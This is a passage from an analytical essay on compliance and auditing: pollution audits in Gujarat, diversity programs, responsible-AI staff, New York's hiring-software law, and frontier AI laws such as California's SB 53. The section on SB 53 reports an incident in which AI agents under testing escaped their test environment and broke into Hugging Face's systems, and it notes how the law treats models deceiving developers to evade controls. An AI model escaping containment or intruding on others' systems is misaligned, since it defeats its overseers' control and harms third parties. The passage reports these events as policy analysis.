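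A summary of Power's research, written for the REF, the British government's assessment of university research, gives value-for-money auditing as an example. Its promoters promised that it would examine whether policies worked, but auditors tended to look at measurable outputs and costs. An auditor of a job training program, for instance, can easily calculate the cost per trainee, but to learn whether the program worked, she would have to know how many trainees found jobs they would not have found anyway.

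Meyer and Rowan expected organizations like hospitals and schools to avoid inspection. Power's argument explains how inspections can multiply without threatening these organizations much, since inspectors mostly examine what the organization has prepared for them. But in his book Power interprets a trend and does not measure how often audits miss bad work.

The best reply to Power is that checking a system can still reveal neglect. An auditor cannot know whether a hospital's emergency generator will start during the next outage, but she can discover that nobody has tested it for three years. The hospital should want to know that before an outage happens. Auditors of internal controls under Sarbanes-Oxley found deficiencies that managers had not disclosed. Power later wrote in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021) that auditing is "not inherently value-subverting" and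 may add value.

Checking records is most effective when the organization did not expect the auditor to ask for them. Suppose 20 of 100 hospitals neglect their generators, and 15 of those 20 have no record of recent tests, while every careful hospital has one. An auditor who asks for the records catches 15 of the 20. Of the 85 hospitals that pass, only 5, or about 6 percent, have a neglected generator. Now suppose hospitals learn that auditors ask for these records, and 12 of the 15 start filling them in without starting the generator. The auditor catches only three, and 17 of the 97 hospitals that pass have a neglected generator. That is about 18 percent, close to the 20 percent among all hospitals.

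She could get around this by asking the staff to start the generator while she watches. Auditors have no such direct test for many duties in employment, privacy and security law.

### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the state regulator. The Gujarat High Court created the system in 1996 with safeguards that appear strict. An audit firm may not examine the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose certification.

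Hardly anyone trusted the audit reports described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

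Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants in two heavily polluted regions. They randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system, which ran in 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept her.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
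3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked some plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants had no warning that this might happen. The table compares the two groups. "Just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 percent of it.

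| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas, but in the back-checks, 59 percent did. The auditors seem to have preferred readings slightly under the limit because a plant that narrowly complies attracts little attention. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

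Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so the reform did more than attract honest firms. These auditors became much more accurate when they had a financial incentive to be, which is evidence against the view in auditing research that auditors who are deeply involved with their clients find it psychologically impossible to be impartial.

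Duflo and colleagues then measured the plants' pollution about six months after the last audits. Plants in the reformed system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system contributed a lot to it. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the difference fell to 0.11, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

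The reductions were mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's habits probably explain this. It threatened to close a plant, or cut off its electricity, in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, compared with more than 70 percent of cases where it was above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. The reform raised the chance of catching a violator, but this raises the expected fine only in proportion to the penalty.

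Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they could not measure how much each contributed. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus mattered. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checked her work, an auditor could take the higher pay and still report inaccurately. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some checks. The reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, by a tentative estimate in which the benefits depend mostly on assumptions about the harm pollution does.

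Credit ratings provide weaker evidence of the same conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of an agency paid by the companies it rated with an agency paid by investors to rate the same companies. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

The Gujarat reform depended on an engineer being able to take a second physical sample at the same outlet, in the same way, a few days after the auditor had left. Without that sample, Duflo and colleagues would not have known that the auditors were lying, and they could not have rewarded accurate reports.

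### Promises and plans under observation

Regulators cannot inspect every facility, so they sometimes let companies police themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act kept a commitment to regulate themselves.

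Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. A company that promises reform to escape a penalty may feel that the promise has already served its purpose. But the threats were not assigned at random, so the threatened companies may also have had worse problems to begin with.

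Facilities with a poor record were significantly less likely to keep their commitments, so self-regulation worked least well where there was most to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of a company's own sense of obligation but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". Their finding about surveillance is encouraging for regulators who can observe the results they regulate. An inspector can learn a good deal about a plant's emissions by visiting often, but would learn mostly about procedures from frequent visits to a personnel office.

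Private certificates show a similar pattern. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China certified to ISO management standards, which cover matters such as quality and environmental management. The firms chose how far to comply with the standards, based partly on whether customers monitored them and what customers might do about a violation. Customers could not have told from the certificate alone which firms complied more.

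Manufacturing plants under planning laws for toxic chemicals, such as the Massachusetts statute, reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did, although these laws seem at first to require even less of a company. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, found this by comparing some 31,000 plants and examining such laws in 14 US states. The plants under planning laws were also more likely to change their production so that it created less pollution in the first place.

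This is good evidence that a process duty can change conduct, even though a cynical manager could have complied just by writing a document. A plausible reason is that pollution often wastes materials. A manager who has to trace where her plant's solvent goes may discover that she is paying for solvent that evaporates, which gives her a reason to fix the leak whether or not the law requires it. In the model of a firm that divides its effort, this is the case where documents make the real work easier.

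Another possible reason is that the public could see the results. Since the late 1980s, federal law has required many plants to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Publication alone cannot explain Bennear's result, because plants in states without planning laws had to report too. But planning may work only or mainly when the results are published. A manager who has written a plan to cut releases knows that neighbors and journalists can look up next year's figure. Bennear had no group of plants that planned without having their releases published, so she could not determine how much planning would achieve without publication.

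The plants also calculated the figures themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study of pollution prevention programs, finds strong evidence that such programs can affect pollution, but warns that better monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. For example, a plant that plans carefully may discover a leak and report more pollution, even though its actual releases haven't changed. If nobody can check its reports, a plant may report the reduction it planned. The reported fall is therefore weaker evidence than the readings in Gujarat, where outsiders took the samples.

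Other planning duties concern results that a plant cannot usefully measure each year. In *Management-Based Strategies* (2006), Coglianese and Nash describe Responsible Care, a program of the US chemical industry's trade association. Member companies must assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train their staff, and inform the surrounding community. Their managers can learn from small leaks and drills, but because major accidents are rare, they lack the yearly total that may have kept the planners in Bennear's study honest.

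### Independence and validity

These studies bear on two properties of a check that people easily confuse. A check is independent if the person making it does not gain more from one answer than from another, which removes the motive to mislead. A check is valid if its result tends to differ depending on whether the thing it is supposed to detect is present.

| | Valid test | Test that cannot detect the result |
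|---|---|---|
| Auditor depends on the company | Old Gujarat system: a working instrument and a false report | A consultant whom the employer chose certifies that it is fair because its managers took a course |
| Auditor is independent | Reformed Gujarat system: a working instrument and a mostly true report | A government inspector confirms that the managers took the course |

The Gujarat reform made auditors more independent but did not change the test. The engineers who did the back-checks also used the same technology and procedures as the auditors, so Duflo and colleagues could attribute the false readings to the auditors' incentives. The other studies in this group also mostly concern motives, such as whether a company keeps its promises when someone is watching. Even the official inspections of US audit firms mainly test whether an auditor gathered enough evidence for her opinion. They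 do not establish whether the accepted kinds of evidence would expose bad controls.

Suppose a regulator copies the whole Gujarat reform to find out whether employers discriminate. It assigns auditors at random, funds them centrally, repeats a fifth of their audits, and pays them a bonus for accuracy. Each auditor checks whether the employer has a grievance procedure and whether its managers attended a course. The auditors report honestly, the repeat audits confirm their findings, and everyone earns the full bonus. The regulator has accurate information about procedures and courses, but still does not know whether any manager refused someone a promotion because of her race.

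If the regulator told the auditors to ignore the checklist and judge for themselves whether the employer is fair, the bonus could make matters worse. Since nobody knows the right answer, the regulator can only reward an auditor for agreeing with the second visitor. An auditor who noticed something subtle, such as how a supervisor talks about his staff, would do better to leave it out, because the second visitor might not notice it. Both would earn the most by relying on signs that anyone can see, such as the grievance procedure. The payment scheme that produced accurate reports in Gujarat would therefore lead auditors here to agree, whether or not they were right.

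Independence can also make an audit less valid. An outsider new to a large company understands its systems less well than someone who has worked with it for years. Duflo and colleagues note that financial auditors need time to learn a client's books, and suggest that assigning them for longer than a year may be better. The people best able to detect a failure are often the least independent, because they work for the company, as Aerojet Rocketdyne's former cybersecurity director did.

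To check whether a test is valid, researchers need another way to learn the truth in at least some cases. In accounting, restatements can provide that check. Where nothing similar exists, a regulator can sometimes create a case with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person who hired a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. In cybersecurity, a regulator could have a specialist break into a company's network with the managers' permission and leave a harmless file, then see whether the assessor finds it.

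If most assessors missed the file, the regulator would know that their assessments were poor at finding intruders. If they all found it, she would learn less, because real intruders may hide better than the specialist did. Planting faults to test the auditors of AI systems has the same limitation. Auditors who find the planted faults may still miss faults that nobody has imagined or knows how to make.

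## When compliance staff change what a firm does

Unlike outside auditors, who visit a few times a year, a company's own compliance staff are there every day and can object before managers make a decision. But they depend on those managers for their budgets and often for their jobs. Research on privacy officers relied on interviews and left unclear whether compliance staff change much. Employment law offers better evidence because larger US employers report the race and sex of their workforce to the government every year. Researchers can therefore see how the race and sex of managers changed after an employer put someone in charge of promoting diversity.

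### Seven diversity programs compared

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They combined the workplaces' annual reports with a telephone survey in which personnel managers listed every diversity program their workplace had ever had and the years it was in place.

Three of the seven programs made someone responsible for results. Affirmative action plans set yearly goals for hiring and promotion, normally with an officer to track them. Diversity committees brought together people from different departments. Some employers also appointed full-time diversity staff. Diversity training and performance evaluations that covered diversity were supposed to reduce managers' bias. Networking and mentoring programs were supposed to give women and minorities the contacts that white men already had.

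Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a program, so an employer that had always favored diversity would not make its programs look effective. They also adjusted for nationwide changes from year to year and for changes at the workplace, such as growth or a lawsuit. The table shows the percentage change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

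| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9 | – | +4 |
| Diversity committee | +19 | +27 | +12 |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11 | +13 | +14 |
| Diversity training | – | −7 | – |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6 | – | −8 |
| Networking | +8 | – | −9 |
| Mentoring | – | +24 | – |

Changes in odds look larger than the changes in headcount they represent. At the average workplace that set up a committee, white women were 23 percent of managers beforehand, and the estimate implies that the committee raised this to about 26 percent. For Black women, it implies a rise from 1.4 to 1.8 percent, or about four more in every 1,000 managers.

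Committees and full-time staff were the only programs followed by gains for all three groups. Affirmative action plans had a negative effect for Black women in manufacturing and a positive one in services, so on average they seem to have had no effect for Black women.

Employers did not favor the programs that worked best. By 2002, 39 percent of the workplaces had diversity training, 19 percent had a committee and 11 percent had full-time staff. Cost does not explain why committees were less common than training, because a committee needs no consultants or new employees. The advice employers received probably explains more, since thousands of consultants were selling training and nobody earned much by recommending a committee. Courts that deferred to diversity programs also gave employers little reason to prefer the effective ones.

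### Why a responsible person made a difference

Kalev and colleagues take their explanation from Weber, who thought that executives should appoint specialists to pursue specialized goals. If diversity is everyone's job, a sales manager will put her sales target first and may never get to diversity. A diversity officer has no sales target, and she reviews the figures every year, so she can tell the sales manager that the sales department has promoted only white men since 2015.

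Committees probably work differently, by making people from several departments take on the goal themselves. At the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, a task force set up groups to analyze the firm's gender gap, recommend changes and monitor the results.

Making someone responsible also improved the other four programs, but each for only one group. Mentoring had no detectable effect on Black women's odds where nobody was responsible, but the estimates imply that it raised them by about 35 percent where somebody was. After networking was introduced, Black men's odds fell by 16 percent where nobody was responsible and by only about 5 percent where somebody was. Perhaps the programs need someone to notice when they lapse, for example when mentors stop meeting the people they are supposed to advise.

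The pattern is similar among federal contractors. At employers without federal contracts, diversity training was followed by falls of 9 percent for white women and 11 percent for Black women. At contractors, it was followed by gains of 11 percent for white women and 9 percent for Black men. Federal rules required contractors to put an official in charge of affirmative action, with "the authority, resources, support of and access to top management" to do the job. President Trump revoked the order behind those rules in January 2025. However, full-time diversity staff did less for Black managers at contractors than elsewhere, which does not fit the pattern.

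Federal enforcement made management more diverse, but signing a federal contract did not by itself. The odds of being a manager rose by about 8 percent for both white women and Black men after a federal compliance review. After a discrimination lawsuit, they rose by about 15 percent for white women and by smaller amounts for the other two groups. Compliance staff therefore do not seem to be a substitute for outside pressure.

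The study was observational. If a new chief executive who cared about diversity appointed a committee and promoted more women in the same year, the committee would appear to have caused the promotions. Kalev and colleagues checked whether an event two or three years before adoption could explain the results, and repeated the analysis with only workplaces that eventually adopted each program. The main findings held both times, which makes hidden differences between employers a less likely explanation, but neither check would detect a change of leadership at the time of adoption. The reports also put nearly everyone above a first-line supervisor into one category, so the women who gained may all have been in junior management.

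A more serious problem with applying the study to other laws is that diversity staff had a number to track. The share of women among managers is available every year and is related to fairness, although it does not measure it, since an employer can promote more women and still discriminate against some of them. An officer responsible for data security has no such figure. The study is therefore strong evidence for giving someone both responsibility and a number to track, but weaker evidence for giving them responsibility alone.

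### How empty structures become real

Some employers presumably appointed diversity staff just to impress a judge or a federal inspector, but those staff may have had an effect anyway. *From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) describes how staff hired for appearances changed a government agency in a post-Communist country. Under outside pressure, the agency adopted a formal method for allocating its budget, but its managers went on allocating money informally. To look as if it was using the method, the agency had to hire people who could produce convincing budget documents. Those people believed in the method, or came to believe in it, and as they gained influence the agency started to use it.

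Symbolic compliance is harder to keep symbolic when it requires expertise. Anyone can hang up a No Smoking sign, but a plausible budget or risk assessment takes somebody with training. A person who has spent years learning a method is unlikely to think it is only for show, and her career depends on it. An employer that wants its compliance to stay symbolic would do better to buy the documents from a consultant, who leaves once they are written.

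Change can also come from above. Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) is about an urban elementary school where teachers had long run their classrooms as they saw fit, regardless of the official accountability rules. Then a new principal began to enforce the rules, which Hallett calls "recoupling", the opposite of decoupling. This caused turmoil. The teachers' established routines no longer counted as good work, they became unsure what did, and many turned against the principal. Meyer and Rowan had predicted that close inspection would cause such conflict.

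The turmoil does not show that enforcing the rules was a mistake. Hallett studied the conflict, not whether the children learned more, and people usually resent losing autonomy. But a compliance officer who starts enforcing a dormant policy should expect opposition from capable colleagues who were doing their jobs well by the old standards. If the policy does not work, she will have caused the conflict for nothing and moved the company from policy–practice decoupling to means–ends decoupling.

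Hallett's study belongs to a line of research that treats institutions as "populated with people" whose dealings with each other give the rules their local meaning, as *Inhabited institutionalism* (2020), a post on Mark Carrigan's blog, explains. The same rule can therefore have opposite effects in two schools. Duncan and Everitt, in *Instantiated Recoupling in Principals' Enactment of Teacher Evaluations*, found principals who avoided the turmoil. State law required them to evaluate their teachers, who found this stressful, so the principals often let them put on a "dog and pony show". A teacher followed the district's instruction policy during the formal evaluation, then went back to her usual way of teaching.

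These principals were supposed to enforce the policy. An official who read only the evaluations would conclude that it was working. The principals probably had sensible reasons for what they did, since they needed their teachers' goodwill all year and evaluations take up very little of the year. Compliance officers are in much the same position with engineers.

The two cases of recoupling show that empty structures can become real without any change in the law. They cannot show how often this happens, because a structure that starts working gives researchers more to write about than one that stays empty for twenty years.

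### Whether a public promise binds

A company can also commit itself in public to more than it currently does. In a paper on corporate social responsibility (CSR), *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) defend such promises even when the company's conduct falls short of them, arguing that talk about ideals can start to change what people in the company do. This is close to Haack and Schoeneborn's idea that a company can become morally entrapped by its own announcements. Journalists, campaigners and employees can all quote the promise. An engineer who thinks a product needs another month of testing has a stronger case if she can point out that the company has told its customers it always does this testing than if she can only offer her own opinion.

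Affirmative action goals provide some evidence for this view. Kalev and colleagues describe research by Jonathan Leonard on 3,091 federal contractors, which found that employers set wildly optimistic goals for hiring white women, Black women and Black men. Hardly any employer met its goals, but the goals still had positive effects. Judging those employers only by whether they met their goals would have missed the improvement.

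Critics reply that a promise mainly delays action and reduces the pressure to do more. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. All three groups became less inclined to seek stricter regulation when told that companies had voluntarily adopted fairly modest environmental programs. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. If the companies then keep their promises, the public gets a modest improvement, but the promises may have prevented a larger one.

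Both effects can occur at once, and their relative importance probably depends on whether anyone can tell that a company has broken its promise. The employers Leonard studied had to write down numbers and update them every year for an agency that could review them. Short and Toffel found that companies kept their commitments to regulate themselves more often when regulators were watching closely. If a company promises to install every urgent security fix within two weeks, critics and staff can cite a missed deadline. They would have very little to cite if it promised only to "take security seriously", because no event clearly breaks that promise.

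If nobody can measure the outcome a law requires, a company can usefully promise only to take particular actions, which may not produce that outcome. Since the SolarWinds case, lawyers may advise companies not to promise even those actions.

### People whose job is responsible AI

Many technology companies now employ people to make their AI systems fair, safe or transparent, a field known as responsible AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of this work published up to August 2025. Nine researchers, five of them at Microsoft, carried out the review. They found clear progress. More practitioners knew about responsible AI, companies had made it a more professional and routine part of their work, and toolkits, guidelines and documentation were in wider use.

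But practitioners often still lacked the expertise, training and organizational support to do the work well, and the tools rarely fitted their product or industry. New equal opportunity offices in the 1970s may have been in roughly the same position, with job titles and procedures in place but uncertain influence. Deng and colleagues want regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance, and researchers to test tools as part of real work instead of treating them as isolated "compliance artifacts".

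These studies cannot show whether responsible-AI staff changed any products, or by how much. Interviews were used in 106 of the 161 studies, with an average of 27 participants, and only two studies included controlled experiments. About 80 percent had participants from the United States, but only nine studies had any from Asia. Nobody has done for responsible AI what Kalev and colleagues did for diversity, and it would be difficult because companies file no annual report on how fair or safe their models are.

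In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied a single startup that makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers. About ten people worked there in development and related roles, and Jarvers was its AI governance officer. The startup's products did not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case later ones did.

Jarvers reduced the relevant parts of the Act to 14 requirements on subjects such as documentation, data, risk and human oversight. In a workshop, the developers split into three groups, compared the requirements with what they already did, and proposed ways to meet them. They saw some requirements as matching what they wanted to do anyway, others as already satisfied by their current work, and the rest as administrative overhead.

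The developers gave priority to requirements that helped users or made their own work easier. They saw requirements that existed mainly for verifying compliance as box-ticking. This fits the economic model in which documents can either help the real work or compete with it. A developer has a reason to keep an accurate record of which data went into a model, because it helps her find the cause of later errors, but she gains nothing from a form that only an auditor will read.

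The evidence covers only what one small team told its own governance officer about the requirements. What the developers said in the workshop may differ from what they would do before a deadline. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos tried to reduce bias by having an outside researcher help run the workshop, and they later tracked how the company implemented three of the requirements.

They suggest explaining to developers how compliance improves the system and protects its users. That should help where a requirement does both. But some requirements exist because outsiders have no reason to take developers' word for what they did, and careful developers will find those the most pointless because they already know what they did. A regulator who dropped every requirement that developers considered useless might drop the ones that catch careless developers. It would be safer to have the system record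 developers' work automatically, which would take little of anyone's time and make the records harder to alter before an audit.

### What gives compliance staff influence

Four features come up repeatedly in law and in arguments about what makes compliance staff effective: a legal duty they can cite, access to information, protection from dismissal, and authority to stop a product. The evidence for the first two is much better than the evidence for the last two.

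A legal duty lets an employee present an objection as the company's problem instead of her own opinion. Diversity training worked better at federal contractors than at other firms. The privacy officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed had more influence when an active regulator enforced a vague law. The duty can be vague, but executives have to believe someone may enforce it.

Diversity officers could show a department its own record because they had access to information. Without that access, an officer knows only what managers choose to tell her and is hardly better placed than an outside assessor. The GDPR requires firms to involve their data protection officer, which should at least make it harder to leave her out.

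The GDPR also gives that officer some protection from dismissal, and some AI laws protect employees who report dangers. Nobody has properly compared companies whose compliance staff have such protection with similar companies whose staff do not. The protection seems likely to help, because employees are more reluctant to contradict an executive who can fire them. But managers can easily get around it by sidelining an officer without firing her, as they did with privacy staff in Waldman's fieldwork.

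The power to stop a product is the hardest of the four to assess, because data protection officers do not have it and neither Kalev and colleagues nor the studies of privacy officers compared staff who could block a decision with staff who could only advise. A veto would let an officer act on what she knows without persuading anyone first. But a company that must give someone a veto has a strong reason to choose a person who will seldom use it.

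When nobody can measure the result, the influence of compliance staff also depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Suppose an officer suspects that a product is unsafe, and no test can settle the matter. If the product goes on sale unless she can show that it is dangerous, she will almost never have the proof to stop it. If it cannot go on sale until she approves it, the product team has to convince her without a test. She will then block some safe products, and her colleagues will blame her for the delay.

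## What AI companies have done under the first AI laws

Kalev and colleagues followed employers for three decades, but most laws written specifically for AI are too recent for a study that long. One of the longest records comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software used in hiring and promotion. The city has enforced it since July 2023.

### Hiring software in New York City

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool, such as software that scores applicants, unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each race and gender group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. For example, if the software recommends 30 percent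 of white applicants, the highest rate, and 24 percent of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.8. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

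For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

Many of the employers that have posted nothing may not be breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether that describes its hiring. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this "unfettered discretion". Of 100 employers that have posted nothing, 60 might use no such software, 30 might use it but believe their recruiters give other things more weight, and ten might be breaking the law. Their websites would all look the same, so an outsider who finds nothing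 cannot conclude that anyone has violated the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. In nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found, the reported ratios were above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have stopped using the software, in which case the law worked, or they may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

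In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) expect similar behavior under the EU's AI Act. For instance, a firm might have a person nominally review a system's output, then argue that the system is not autonomous enough to fall under the Act. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little documentation of such tactics so far.

New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". Among 32 companies, the city's consumer protection agency had found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found 17 possible cases, according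 to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to a comptroller's newsletter reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The student investigators had the same problem with missing disclosures, but a regulator can ask an employer what software it uses.

### Safety frameworks that companies write for themselves

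California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the companies it covers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must address ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses internally. The company only has to describe its approach to each subject. SB 53 does not set the thresholds, prescribe any test or define an unacceptable level of risk.

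The law does define catastrophic risk, roughly as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of conduct, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

Once a company publishes its framework, it is legally bound by it. "Once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it", Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, told Fortune. A company that promises to run ten safety tests before every release and runs nine has broken the law, while a company that promises one test and runs it has not. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

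SB 53 also requires a company to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, with summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The company's framework has to explain how it decides which modifications are substantial, so the company largely writes that rule too. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements by a company about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that expected a new model to earn $10 million a day would lose more by delaying it a day than by paying the maximum penalty for one violation.

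All of these duties concern process or honesty. SB 53 never requires that a model be aligned or safe. This omission was deliberate, and there is a reasonable argument for it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence about the risks so that later laws can be better. By that standard, it should be judged mainly on how much the government learns from it.

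New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same "core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice offers one way to meet them. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It therefore cannot leave out loss of control, but it still decides how much risk is acceptable.

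| Rule | Applies from | Who writes the framework | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | The company | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The company describes how it uses outside assessors |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The company | 72 hours | No mandatory audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | The company | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
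| EU code of practice | August 2025, for companies that sign | The company, covering four required risks | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

### An incident that nobody had to report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state of California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

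That is understandable given how the statute defines a "critical safety incident." Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An escape that hurts nobody can therefore fall outside the definition entirely.

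This is a serious defect in a law meant to produce evidence, because regulators need to hear about near misses like this one. The public found out anyway, because the incident had a victim outside the company and OpenAI disclosed it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it. Illinois's law closely follows California's definitions, so its shorter deadline might not have produced a report either.

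Employees can also provide information, as the former security director at Aerojet Rocketdyne did. SB 53 forbids companies from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation. However, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify.

### Missing standards in the EU

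The EU's AI Act sets general requirements, like accuracy and human oversight, for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or to decide who receives public benefits. European standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline to turn these requirements into technical specifications, and the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act to 2027 and 2028. The Commission had still not approved the sector-specific standards when *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) described this gap.

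For now, companies are working out for themselves what compliance requires. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* gives the example of a government agency that uses AI to look for benefit fraud. No standard specifies how many innocent people the system may flag, so the agency or its vendor writes down a figure it considers acceptable. If people who were wrongly flagged later sue, the court will probably look at that document to decide what the law required.

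If courts defer to companies' documents about AI, that would be legal endogeneity, the process Edelman found in US employment law. So far this is a prediction, because courts have not decided enough AI cases to show whether they will. The precedent in hiring is not encouraging. Federal guidelines from 1978 set technical standards for employment tests under Title VII, but they were written for paper-and-pencil tests. Nobody has written an equivalent for machine learning, so companies that run AI hiring tools are setting their own standards.

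Deckenbrunnen and colleagues are less worried about the delay. They think some legal uncertainty is useful because it gives developers, auditors and regulators time to work out what an abstract requirement means in practice, and that a standard written too early would cut this process short. This is plausible if regulators see what companies are doing and argue with them about it, but if companies work out the meaning alone, the delay only gives them more time to settle on a convenient one.

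### OpenAI's two frameworks

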